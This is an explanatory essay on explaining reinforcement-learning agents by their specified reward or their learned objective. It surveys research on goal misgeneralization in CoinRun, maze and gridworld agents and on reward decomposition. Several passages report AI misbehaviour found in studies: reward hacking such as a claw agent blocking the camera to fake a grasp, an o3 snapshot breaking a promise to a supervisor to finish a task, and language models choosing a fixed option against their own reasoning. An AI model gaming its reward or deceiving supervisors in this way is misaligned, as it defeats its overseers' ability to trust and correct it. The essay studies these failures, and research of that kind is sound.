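# Explaining an AI agent by the reward it was given or by the objective it learned

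## The reward a designer writes and the objective an agent learns

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by trial and error. The system, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a programming task, and after each action it receives a number, the reward, from a function that the designer wrote. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that brought in more reward become more likely. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain why a trained agent acts as it does, and many of its methods do this in terms of reward. An explanation might be that the agent went left because it expected more points on that side. This assumes that the agent learned to pursue what the designer rewarded, but it may have learned to pursue something else that happened to earn the same points.

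At each moment the environment is in some *state*, for example the position of every piece on a board. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the reward for that step arrives. The *policy* is the agent's rule for picking actions. In current systems a neural network computes it, usually as a probability for each available action. Training aims at the total reward over a whole run, or *episode*, and most algorithms discount that total: they multiply a reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 8 that arrives two steps late counts as 2. The *value function* gives the discounted total that an agent can expect from a state s if it follows its policy from there on:

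V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward for the next action, r₂ is the reward for the one after it, and E is the average over any randomness in the environment and the policy. A *Q-value* is the same total for a given first action a, so Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γV(s′)], where s′ is the next state.

Some agents compute a Q-value for every action and choose the action with the largest. Actor-critic agents have two parts: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which is a learned value function. During training, when an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the algorithm makes the actor more likely to repeat it. After training, the actor chooses actions without the critic, so an engineer could delete the critic without changing the agent's choices.

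### Three objectives and the gaps between them

People use "goal" to mean at least three things when they talk about an AI agent. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give each its own name, following earlier work by Ortega and others. The *ideal objective*, or intended goal, is the behaviour the designer has in mind. The *design objective*, or specified reward, is the formula the designer builds the system with. The *revealed objective*, or learned objective, is the one that best describes what the system then does.

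An agent's learned objective is the goal that best accounts for what it does once trained, including in situations unlike its training. Shah and colleagues call a goal consistent with an agent's behaviour in some setting if the behaviour there can be viewed as doing that task well. They do not require the agent to represent the goal internally or desire it, and they note that several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour. A claim about a learned objective is therefore a hypothesis, and the agent's behaviour in new situations can count against it.

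The intended goal and the specified reward can differ before training starts. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) call a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards fail to match the designer's preferences, and they call gaining high reward by exploiting the mismatch *reward hacking*. In one of their examples, people trained an agent to grab a ball with a claw by giving feedback on what they saw. The agent learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping and so earned reward. Researchers at DeepMind call such behavior specification gaming and compare it to a student copying a classmate's homework. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, one source of misspecification is that reward functions often mix what people want for its own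 sake with what they want only as a means.

In goal misgeneralization, the learned objective differs from the specified reward, which can happen even when the reward is flawless. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice tended to meet her friends in restaurants, so "book restaurants" and "arrange the meetings Alice wants" fitted the training equally well. When the pandemic comes, Alice wants a video call, but the assistant competently books a table. Goal misgeneralization requires this competence. An agent that gets stuck in a corner of an unfamiliar room has also failed to generalize, but nobody would say it had a different goal.

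Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a formal test. They compare two accounts of a trajectory τ, the record of what the policy did in the new environment. One account treats the policy as an agent that optimizes some reward function R, and averages over the candidates:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η(R)

where η(R) is the weight that R had before anyone saw the behaviour. The other account treats the policy as a device, a fixed rule with no aim, and averages over such rules in the same way to get p_dev(τ). A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little of the training reward in the new environment and yet p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average. The same ingredients give each candidate R a posterior weight, proportional to p_agt(τ | R) · η(R), so the method returns a spread of possible objectives and seldom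 a single one. (Langosco and colleagues call the training reward the "intended objective", which does no harm in toy games where the designer wants exactly what the reward pays for.) Shah and colleagues add a further condition: the agent must also be capable of the intended goal in the new setting.

We can distinguish reward hacking from goal misgeneralization by asking how highly the training reward would have scored the bad behaviour. A high score points to a flaw in the reward, and a low score points to a flaw in what the agent learned. Sometimes we don't know how the behaviour would have scored. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected goal misgeneralization but left the case open. They guessed that the model had learned to be informative from questions that were mostly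 harmless. But OpenAI had told the people who compared answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred this sort of answer, in which case the model did what it was rewarded for.

### What a faithful explanation has to report

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software, distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the system's true reasoning process. In the paper's example, a judge sees a software prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason for it, and believes that the software reasoned that way. A plausible but unfaithful reason may be the worst case here, because the judge will act on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) keeps the distinction and adds that nobody can observe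 the decision process directly, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxy measures that rest on different assumptions.

A faithful explanation of an RL agent's choice identifies what produced it. "It went left because the critic predicts more reward there" may be true of the critic, but in an actor-critic agent the actor chooses the action. The sentence therefore explains the choice only if the critic's prediction is connected to what the actor learned, and it may not be. Langosco and colleagues found an agent whose actor and critic had learned different proxies, meaning features that correlated with the reward in training.

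### Whether the reward is the agent's goal

Reward is central to the explanation literature. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists "reward-explaining" as one of four families of methods. One such technique, reward decomposition, splits the reward into named parts so that people can see which part favoured which action. Towers, Du and colleagues state the convention behind this work in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025). They argue that because RL agents aim to maximise their rewards over time, the reward function can be used to describe an agent's overall goal. They trained four agents on the game Ms. Pacman, each with its own reward function (one rewarded eating dots, another penalised staying alive), and asked people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its decisions. They treated the reward function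 from training as the correct answer, calling it an "objective ground truth".

A precedent for the convention is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the claim that we can think of all goals and purposes as the maximization of expected total reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out when this is true. They treat a goal as a preference ordering over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and prove that a reward function with a discount can express the ordering if and only if the ordering satisfies five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected-utility theory. The fifth fixes how much a preference between two futures shrinks when the same step precedes both. Some ordinary-sounding goals violate the axioms, such as maximizing one quantity while keeping the expected total of another above a limit. These results concern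 whether a designer can write a goal as a reward, not what an agent trained on that reward ends up pursuing. Bowling and colleagues also treat the designer's goals and the agent's own as separate cases.

A better, practical defence of Towers and colleagues is that their agents play the same game they trained on and choose actions by Q-values, which the algorithm fits to the specified reward. In familiar situations, a competent agent of this type does behave as if it were maximizing the reward.

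The agent may also behave as if it were maximizing something else. For example, the agent that loses half a point for every timestep it stays alive might have learned only to head for the nearest ghost. It would score about as well as an agent that had learned to lose a life by the quickest route. The two would behave differently only after Ms. Pacman eats an energy pill, when the ghosts turn blue and she can eat them. Agents that die quickly would seldom get that far. Both agents would have the same "ground truth" label, because the label records which reward function the researchers used.

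Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued more generally in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target. In the policy-gradient algorithms Turner has in mind, reward is a number that sets how strongly the algorithm reinforces the computations that came before it. Suppose a robot puts trash in a can and a person presses the reward button. The robot's computations just before the reward were presumably about trash, so the algorithm strengthens those. If none of them were about the button, the algorithm has no computations about the button to strengthen.

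Turner then answers the objection that training must produce agents that want reward because it selects for agents that get reward. Training, Turner argues, selects just as hard for whatever goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution similarly selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly care about other things. Turner concludes that trained agents will not primarily value the reward signal for its own sake, and that a reward function is better understood as a schedule of reinforcement than as a statement of goals.

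A researcher who says that a Ms. Pacman agent pursues its reward usually means that it cares about dots, because dots give reward, not that it cares about a number in the computer's memory. Turner's point about the signal doesn't challenge that belief, but the selection argument does, because training could also select an agent that pursues some other feature of the screen that goes along with the dots.

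The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites one reply to Turner, the writer Gwern's view that a broad range of RL algorithms do have reward as their target. The argument relies on meta-learning, in which training produces an agent that itself learns. For example, an agent might choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward, with the rewarded lever changing from time to time. A simple network without memory will keep pulling the old lever after a change. A network with memory, which receives its past rewards as input, can learn to switch after a few failures with no further training. Its behaviour follows the reward, even though a plain policy-gradient algorithm trained it.

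Designers build some agents to choose actions based on predicted reward. Ngo and colleagues describe PlaNet, which predicts the results of many possible action sequences, estimates the reward of each with a reward model, and uses these estimates to choose among them. But the agent learned the reward model, and Ngo and colleagues observe that if the model has a systematic bias, better planning can make the agent more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

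The best evidence against Turner comes from language models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each snapshot on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished at all costs. Each copy was then given a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time after training on those in which it rewards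 honesty. The figures for an earlier snapshot were 40% and 24%. The model seems to have become more sensitive to what the grader rewards over the course of RL.

Turner has since conceded that language models are already familiar with the idea of reward when RL begins, so training has something to strengthen. Turner still predicts that standard RL will not spontaneously produce a model that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward, and that tries to influence the reward signal itself. The o3 result does not demonstrate such a model, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it values the grader's approval only as a means to some other end, and breaking a promise is not tampering with the reward signal. Ordinary cheating is not sufficient evidence either. As Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling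 Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a model can reward-hack out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about reward.

The o3 result supports the explainability convention less than it might seem to. A model that follows the grader and a model that follows its developers' wishes behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues had to artificially separate what the grader rewarded from what the developers wanted before they could tell which kind of model they had. Whether the specified reward describes an agent's goal therefore depends on the agent, and a good training score is not enough to establish it.

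### A corridor with a coin

A small constructed example shows why the score doesn't settle which objective an agent learned. It borrows its idea from CoinRun, a video game in which Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a coin. The agent can step left or right in a corridor of five cells. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Each step, including the one that reaches the coin, subtracts 1, and the discount is 0.9. In training, the coin is always in cell 5 and the agent starts in any of the other cells. In the test, the coin is in cell 1 and the agent starts in cell 3.

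| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | possible start | possible start | possible start | possible start | coin |
| Test | coin | | start | | |

Two candidate objectives can be written as reward functions that both subtract 1 per step. "Reach the coin" gives 10 and ends the episode when the agent enters the cell that holds the coin, and "reach the right end" does the same when the agent enters cell 5. The coin is in cell 5 in every training episode, so the two functions return the same reward for every step the agent could take. Any policy therefore earns the same discounted total under both, and every action has the same Q-value. The best move from each of cells 1 to 4 is to the right under both functions. An agent that has learned to reach the coin and an agent that has learned to reach the right end therefore leave identical training records,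 and more episodes of the same kind would not distinguish them. Researchers who work on inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of rewards from behaviour, call this non-identifiability.

The test is a *distinguishing environment*, a situation in which two candidate objectives lead to different actions. From cell 3, the coin is to the left and the right end is to the right, so the agent's first step is evidence against one of the two objectives. It does not rule out every alternative, because the rule "always step right", which has no destination, also fits the whole training record and gives the same first step in the test as "reach the right end".

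## Experiments in which agents learned a different objective from the one rewarded

In 2022 Langosco and colleagues ran the corridor test, with the coin moved, on neural networks in a real game. Other researchers have since varied the games, the rewards and the type of system. In these experiments, researchers choose a proxy that coincides with the reward in training, train an agent until it does well, then test it where the two no longer coincide to see which one it pursues.

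### The coin, the cheese and the keys

CoinRun is a platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin, which ends the episode. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorizing a few routes, and it sees only the pixels on the screen. In training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. In the test, they put it at a random place that the agent could reach. The trained agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end.

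Someone who explained the agent's jumps by the specified reward would say it was heading for the coin. This explanation always looked right in training, but in the test it was false by the time the agent ran past the coin, if not earlier.

"Move right" fits the behaviour better, but the agent might have been heading for the wall that the coin used to stand beside. To check, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. It reached that wall 114 times and walked through it every time, although its critic gave the highest value to standing at the wall. The researchers also worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. The trained agent missed it less often, so it may have been weakly drawn to the coin. The experiment shows that the agent's objective was not the one its designers rewarded, but it can't establish exactly what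 the objective was.

When the coin's position was random in just 2% of training levels, agents went for the coin much more reliably in the test, and more randomization made them more reliable still.

Varying the goal's position slightly helped less in a maze game where the agent is a mouse rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent went to that corner in the test wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the cheese placed within a region around the corner, using a larger region for each agent. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents still used location as a proxy until the region was so large that going to the corner was no longer a perfect strategy even in training.

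In a third game, Keys and Chests, the agent learned a proxy that was a means to the reward. The agent uses up a key to open each chest and is rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key it could find did well. In the test mazes, which held twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour lowered its discounted return. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show what the agent is carrying. "It is fetching a key so that it can open a chest" explains why the agent collects the first few keys, but is no longer true once it holds enough keys for the remaining chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn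 proxies like this one because they come up more often than the reward or are simpler to learn.

### A preference for yellow

In a second version of the maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line at a random position. They then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). The specified reward doesn't explain this choice, because the agent had never been rewarded for reaching either object. The choice was a mistake if the designer wanted the agent to reach lines rather than yellow things, but the training reward was consistent with either goal.

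Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze to investigate why the agent had seemed to follow colour rather than shape. They noticed that when the game shrank its images for the agent, lines disappeared about half of the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. After they redrew the objects to remove this difference, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem, which suggests that the agents had not all simply learned to follow colour over shape. Their training differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on.

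The reason seems to be that an image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line in either of those grids, and which one it came to rely on was arbitrary. A green line is hard to make out in the red grid, where the yellow gem stands out, but both objects are visible in the green grid. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think that the agents that went for the line were the ones using the green grid.

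The grids don't fully explain the agents' preferences. An agent's preference for green lines over red ones predicted its preference for yellow gems over red lines only moderately well (R² = 0.56). One agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, as though it had learned shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly competent. So even a correct account of one agent's objective may not hold for another agent trained with the same code and reward.

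### When success changes the situation

The researchers in these experiments rearranged the game by hand, but Shah and colleagues describe agents that brought about the change themselves. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent gains 1 point for an apple and loses 1 point for colliding with a monster. Shields earn no points, but a monster that runs into a shielded agent destroys both itself and the shield. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, so picking up shields was usually wise. When the researchers let it play for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. By then it had nothing to protect itself from, so the explanation suggested by the reward function, that it took shields for protection, no longer fit.

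This agent had only partly replaced one goal with another. It collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes, but it neglected apples less than a pure shield collector would. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which had experienced stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200. In a related gridworld, an agent that never stopped learning was rewarded for chopping trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. While it was clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it was good enough to cut down nearly all the trees, it did so, and it received almost no reward for a long period before it learned to leave some standing.

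Nobody designed the next case to fail. A team had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world in an order that it did not know, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. A partner bot that knew the order was often present in training. The agent learned to follow it and to remember the route after the partner disappeared. Shah and colleagues report what happened when a different partner visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it from penalty to penalty and did far worse than a policy that acts at random. It even received its past rewards as an input, so the information that something was wrong was available to it. To explain these moves by the specified reward, one would have to suppose that the agent expected the next sphere to pay after a whole series of spheres had cost it points. "Follow the partner" is a much simpler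 account. (Training included a side task of predicting where the partner was, which may have made following easier to learn, but no reward for following.)

Shah and colleagues also found the pattern in Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, without any reinforcement learning. Their prompt gave ten examples of evaluating an arithmetic expression by first asking the user for the unknown values, and every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher asked for the values it needed when an expression had one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was, even though the prompt told it to give the answer once all the values were known. The examples fit "ask at least one question, then answer" as well as they fit the more natural explanation, that the model asks a question because it lacks some information.

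### How many revealing levels are enough

The 2% result in CoinRun suggests that an easy remedy is to include a few training levels that separate the proxy from the goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out when a few such levels are not enough. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, and distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than an amount C short of the best possible return on the true goal.

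Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues only the proxy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. On average, then,

shortfall in training ≤ (1 − α) · 0 + α · 1 = α

In practice, training stops near the best policy, say within ε of the best average return. If α is no larger than ε, the proxy-pursuing policy is good enough that training could produce it. If a fraction β of levels are distinguishing after deployment, this policy can then fall short by more than βC. An agent could therefore come within 0.01 of the best training score and still fail on almost every level after deployment.

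This proves only that training may produce such an agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how often it does in three gridworlds. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents in a cheese-in-the-corner maze and a version of Keys and Chests pursued the proxy until it called for different behavior from the rewarded goal in about 10% of levels. In a maze where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough for agents to stop pursuing it. The 2% that worked in CoinRun may therefore not be enough in other tasks.

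Their remedy is to train against an adversary, a second process that chooses levels on which the agent has high *regret*. Regret is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's return. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps presenting those levels. A perfect policy that can see the whole level has zero regret everywhere, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If training comes within ε of that minimum, the agent's regret is guaranteed to be at most ε on every level, including those it will meet in deployment.

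Actual adversaries are less thorough. The strongest one could edit levels and was given the exact best return for each. It prevented the failure in most settings, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues judged it remarkably robust even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. When the same adversary had to estimate the best return from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. High returns are hard to reach by chance in levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated how much return the agent was missing. The approach also assumes that the designers can generate distinguishing levels and that their reward is correct on them.

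The adversary can also help explain an agent's behavior. It selects levels without anyone having to identify the proxy in advance, so those levels are good places to look for a difference between the learned objective and the specified reward. Each level still needs checking, because an agent also has high regret on levels that are merely too hard for it.

### Lower scores without a wrong goal

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tried to rule out difficulty as the explanation by making Atari games easier, for instance by stopping all the cars in a game about crossing a road. They compared trained agents with more than 120 people on 15 games. People did better on the altered version than on the original in 13 games and worse in two, while the agents mostly did much worse. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the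 agents that learned from pixels alone, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned misaligned policies. In Pong, a tennis-like game, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball. Earlier work had found that agents use the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball is, and they play badly if the opponent stands still. Maps of which pixels matter to the agent had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so viewers got the impression that the agent was tracking the ball properly.

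The Pong agent may not have learned a wrong goal. "It moved up to return the ball" may well be a correct description of what it was trying to do, but its way of locating the ball failed, so it could no longer play competently. The CoinRun agent still played well. A fall in score alone is therefore not evidence of a wrong goal, since it can also result from lost competence. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked whether their failing agents were still competent by scoring them on the proxy. On the distinguishing levels, the agents earned little of the true reward and much of the proxy reward. Langosco and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices is a formal version of the same check.

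In one of the Atari examples, the fault may lie in the reward rather than in what the agent learned. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to reach her joey, and Blüml and colleagues note that agents prioritize killing enemies over the rescue. But the game awards points for punching enemies, so an agent that punches a lot may have learned the specified reward correctly. In that case, an explanation in terms of points would be accurate.

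### Agents with more than one objective

The agents so far have each been described by a single objective, such as "move right". *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn, Alex and Krueger, 2023) found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and that it was often impossible to explain which one an agent would choose. The paper suggests that subtle features of the environment determine the choice. If so, a statement that an agent pursues a particular goal may be true only in some settings.

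Brown and Young (2026) measured such mixtures on a much larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents learned to reach an object in small random mazes. The object had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Agents earned 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 points for every other step. Twelve agents trained on one object each. Another 96 trained on one object and then on a second, which might share the first object's colour, shape or both. The remaining 190 of the 298 agents trained with a worthless distractor object in the maze.

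Brown and Young then offered each agent pairs of objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, running 100 mazes for each pair. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that had never belonged to a rewarded object. For most pairs, the specified reward doesn't predict which object the agent will reach first. For example, a reward for red crosses gives an agent no reason to prefer a blue ring to a green diamond.

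The choices were orderly anyway. Brown and Young gave every object a score V for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players, in which the chance that the agent picks A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the more popular object in each remaining pair. Excluding near-ties, 89.7% of these predictions were correct. This would not happen if the agents behaved erratically or had circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A list of scores also describes a learned objective more informatively than a single name, because it covers what the agent will do when its favourite object is absent.

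Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. In the earlier maze, where the researchers used a different network and different images, colour mattered more and the agents preferred yellow gems, so neither preference is a general rule.

The agents also kept their earlier goals after later training. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross of another colour kept strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds, although it had received no reward for either since the first stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned much less about the new feature.

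Brown and Young tried to predict all this from the training history alone, with a method they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, one for each colour and shape, and simulates training on those. An object is a list φ of ones and zeros that marks its features. Its value is v = φ · Sw, where S is a table, the same for all agents, of how readily agents learn each feature and how much learning one feature affects another. The simulated agent reaches a goal object with probability e^v / (1 + e^v). Training raises this probability, with a term of strength τ that stops the agent from becoming perfectly reliable. Setting the gradient to zero shows that training on a goal ends when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. If a stage begins with numbers w₀, it ends with

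w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ

The numerator is the amount by which the new goal's value falls short of 1/τ at the start of the stage. Training during the stage makes up that shortfall and distributes the increase over the object's features. If one of the features already has a high value from earlier training, the shortfall is small and the new feature gains little.

The effect appears in a simplified case where all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect one another, 1/τ is 2, and every value starts at 0.

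| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After both stages, a red cross is worth 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 to the agent, the same as it is to an agent trained only on red crosses. The two agents would perform identically in mazes that contain only a red cross. But a red diamond is worth 2.5 to the two-stage agent, so it would usually choose the diamond over the cross. Someone who explained the agent by its current reward function would get this choice wrong, and nothing in its current training would reveal the error.

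Brown and Young fitted the method's 57 parameters to agents trained in one stage, then used them to predict the choices of agents trained in two. The error, measured as the divergence between predicted and actual choices, was 0.185, compared with 0.264 for a version that considered only the last stage and 0.378 for predicting all outcomes as equally likely. A version that considered both stages but ignored their order did nearly as well when fitted to all the agents, so the order seems to matter less than the fact that both stages happened.

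The experiments used one type of network, one algorithm and one type of maze, and each agent trained with a single random seed. The single seed is an important limit because seeds mattered so much in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results. With hundreds of agents, the effects of individual seeds should largely average out in the general patterns, but the prediction for any particular agent could still be wrong.

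### Language models with a correct reward

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built what is in effect CoinRun for language models. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option questions and used RL to reward correct answers. In one version of the training set, the correct answer was always option A, so solving the problem and simply choosing A earned the same correctness reward. The test questions were new, with the correct option in random positions.

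After training on questions with shuffled options, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, got about 67% of the test questions right and chose A 33% of the time. After training on questions where the correct answer was always A, it got 26% right and chose A 99% of the time. The same change in training lowered Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy from 82% to 31%. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly stayed accurate and did not learn to always choose A.

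Some of the models still worked out the right number in their written reasoning, then chose A although A was a different number. A language model that judged the reasoning found this on 66% of test questions for Qwen2.5-3B, but a simple check for the correct number found it on only 19%, so its frequency is uncertain. In these cases, someone explaining the choice by the reward would wrongly say that the model chose A because it had worked out that A was correct.

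Mishra and colleagues also tested whether position or content determined the model's choice. They used a question unrelated to mathematics, with one harmful option and one honest one. The biased Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B. This was a single question, but the effect of swapping the options rules out the idea that the model had come to prefer harm. Further training on shuffled questions helped some models more than others. After that training, two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of questions from other subjects.

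These models answered one question at a time rather than acting over many steps as agents do. "Choose A" also resembles the corridor rule "always step right" more than a goal of reaching a particular place.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately set up an even sharper split between the rewarded objective and the learned one. They first taught a small model to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. The questions under the two labels are identical. They then used RL to reward correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The model had learned to behave like Alice, whereas someone who knew only that it was rewarded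 for correct answers would have expected accuracy to improve under both labels. Barzdukas and colleagues present this as proof that such a failure can exist. Because they trained the model to refuse, the result isn't evidence that the failure arises naturally.

Their mathematical analysis is relevant to ordinary training too. It uses an idealized model, a weighted mixture of fixed policies in which RL changes only the weights. The weights of policies that earn less than the best reward shrink toward zero. If several policies tie for the best reward, the one that started with the most weight keeps extending its lead. Coin-seeking and right-running tie in this way when the coin is always on the right, so in the idealized model, whichever tendency was stronger before training gets further ahead.

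None of these experiments gives a failure rate for deployed systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still illustrates goal misgeneralization with the agent and the moved coin. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples are little evidence of how likely the failure is in practice. They propose a more systematic study that would vary the features that stayed fixed during training and count what fraction of them lead the system to pursue a different goal. Brown and Young did something close to this for colours and shapes in a maze. The list of fixed features would be far longer for an assistant that works in the real world. Shah and colleagues include the absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water in developed countries.

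## How reward decomposition explains a choice

The wrong explanations in the experiments above were ones a person might give after reading the reward function. Reward decomposition instead builds explanations from numbers the agent computes when it chooses. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) developed it in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* for agents that choose actions by their Q-values. A Q-value gives the expected reward as a single number, so it doesn't show where that reward comes from. In a racing game, for example, swerving may have the highest Q-value because it brings the car closer to the goal or because it avoids a crash.

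Many reward functions are already sums of parts. The reward for agents that play the video game Dota 2, for example, adds up more than ten quantities, such as net worth, kills and deaths. Normally the agent receives only the total. Reward decomposition gives it each part separately:

R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a)

where c stands for a type of reward. The agent then learns a separate Q-value for each type, Q_c(s, a), which counts only rewards of that type. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the components add up to the ordinary Q-value:

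Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

The agent still takes the action whose components have the largest total, so the components are part of the calculation that produces the choice. They are also accurate predictions if they all refer to the policy the agent actually follows. Whether they do depends on how the agent learns them.

### Three ways to learn the components

Juozapaitis and colleagues compared three algorithms: HRA, drSARSA and drQ. In all of them, the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r_c of each type, and arrives in a new state s′. It then adjusts each component:

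Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one in square brackets. The algorithms differ only in a′, the action they assume will come next.

Suppose that in s′ the agent can go left to some gold or right to some treasure. Either move ends the episode. The gold component is 8 for left and 0 for right, and the treasure component is 0 for left and 10 for right. The discount is 0.9, and the step to s′ earned no reward. The new estimates are as follows.

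| Algorithm | Assumed next action a′ | Gold | Treasure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | the best action for each component separately | 7.2 | 9 | 16.2 |
| drSARSA, if the agent goes right | the action the agent actually takes | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| drSARSA, if the agent tries left | the action the agent actually takes | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 |
| drQ | the action with the largest total | 0 | 9 | 9 |

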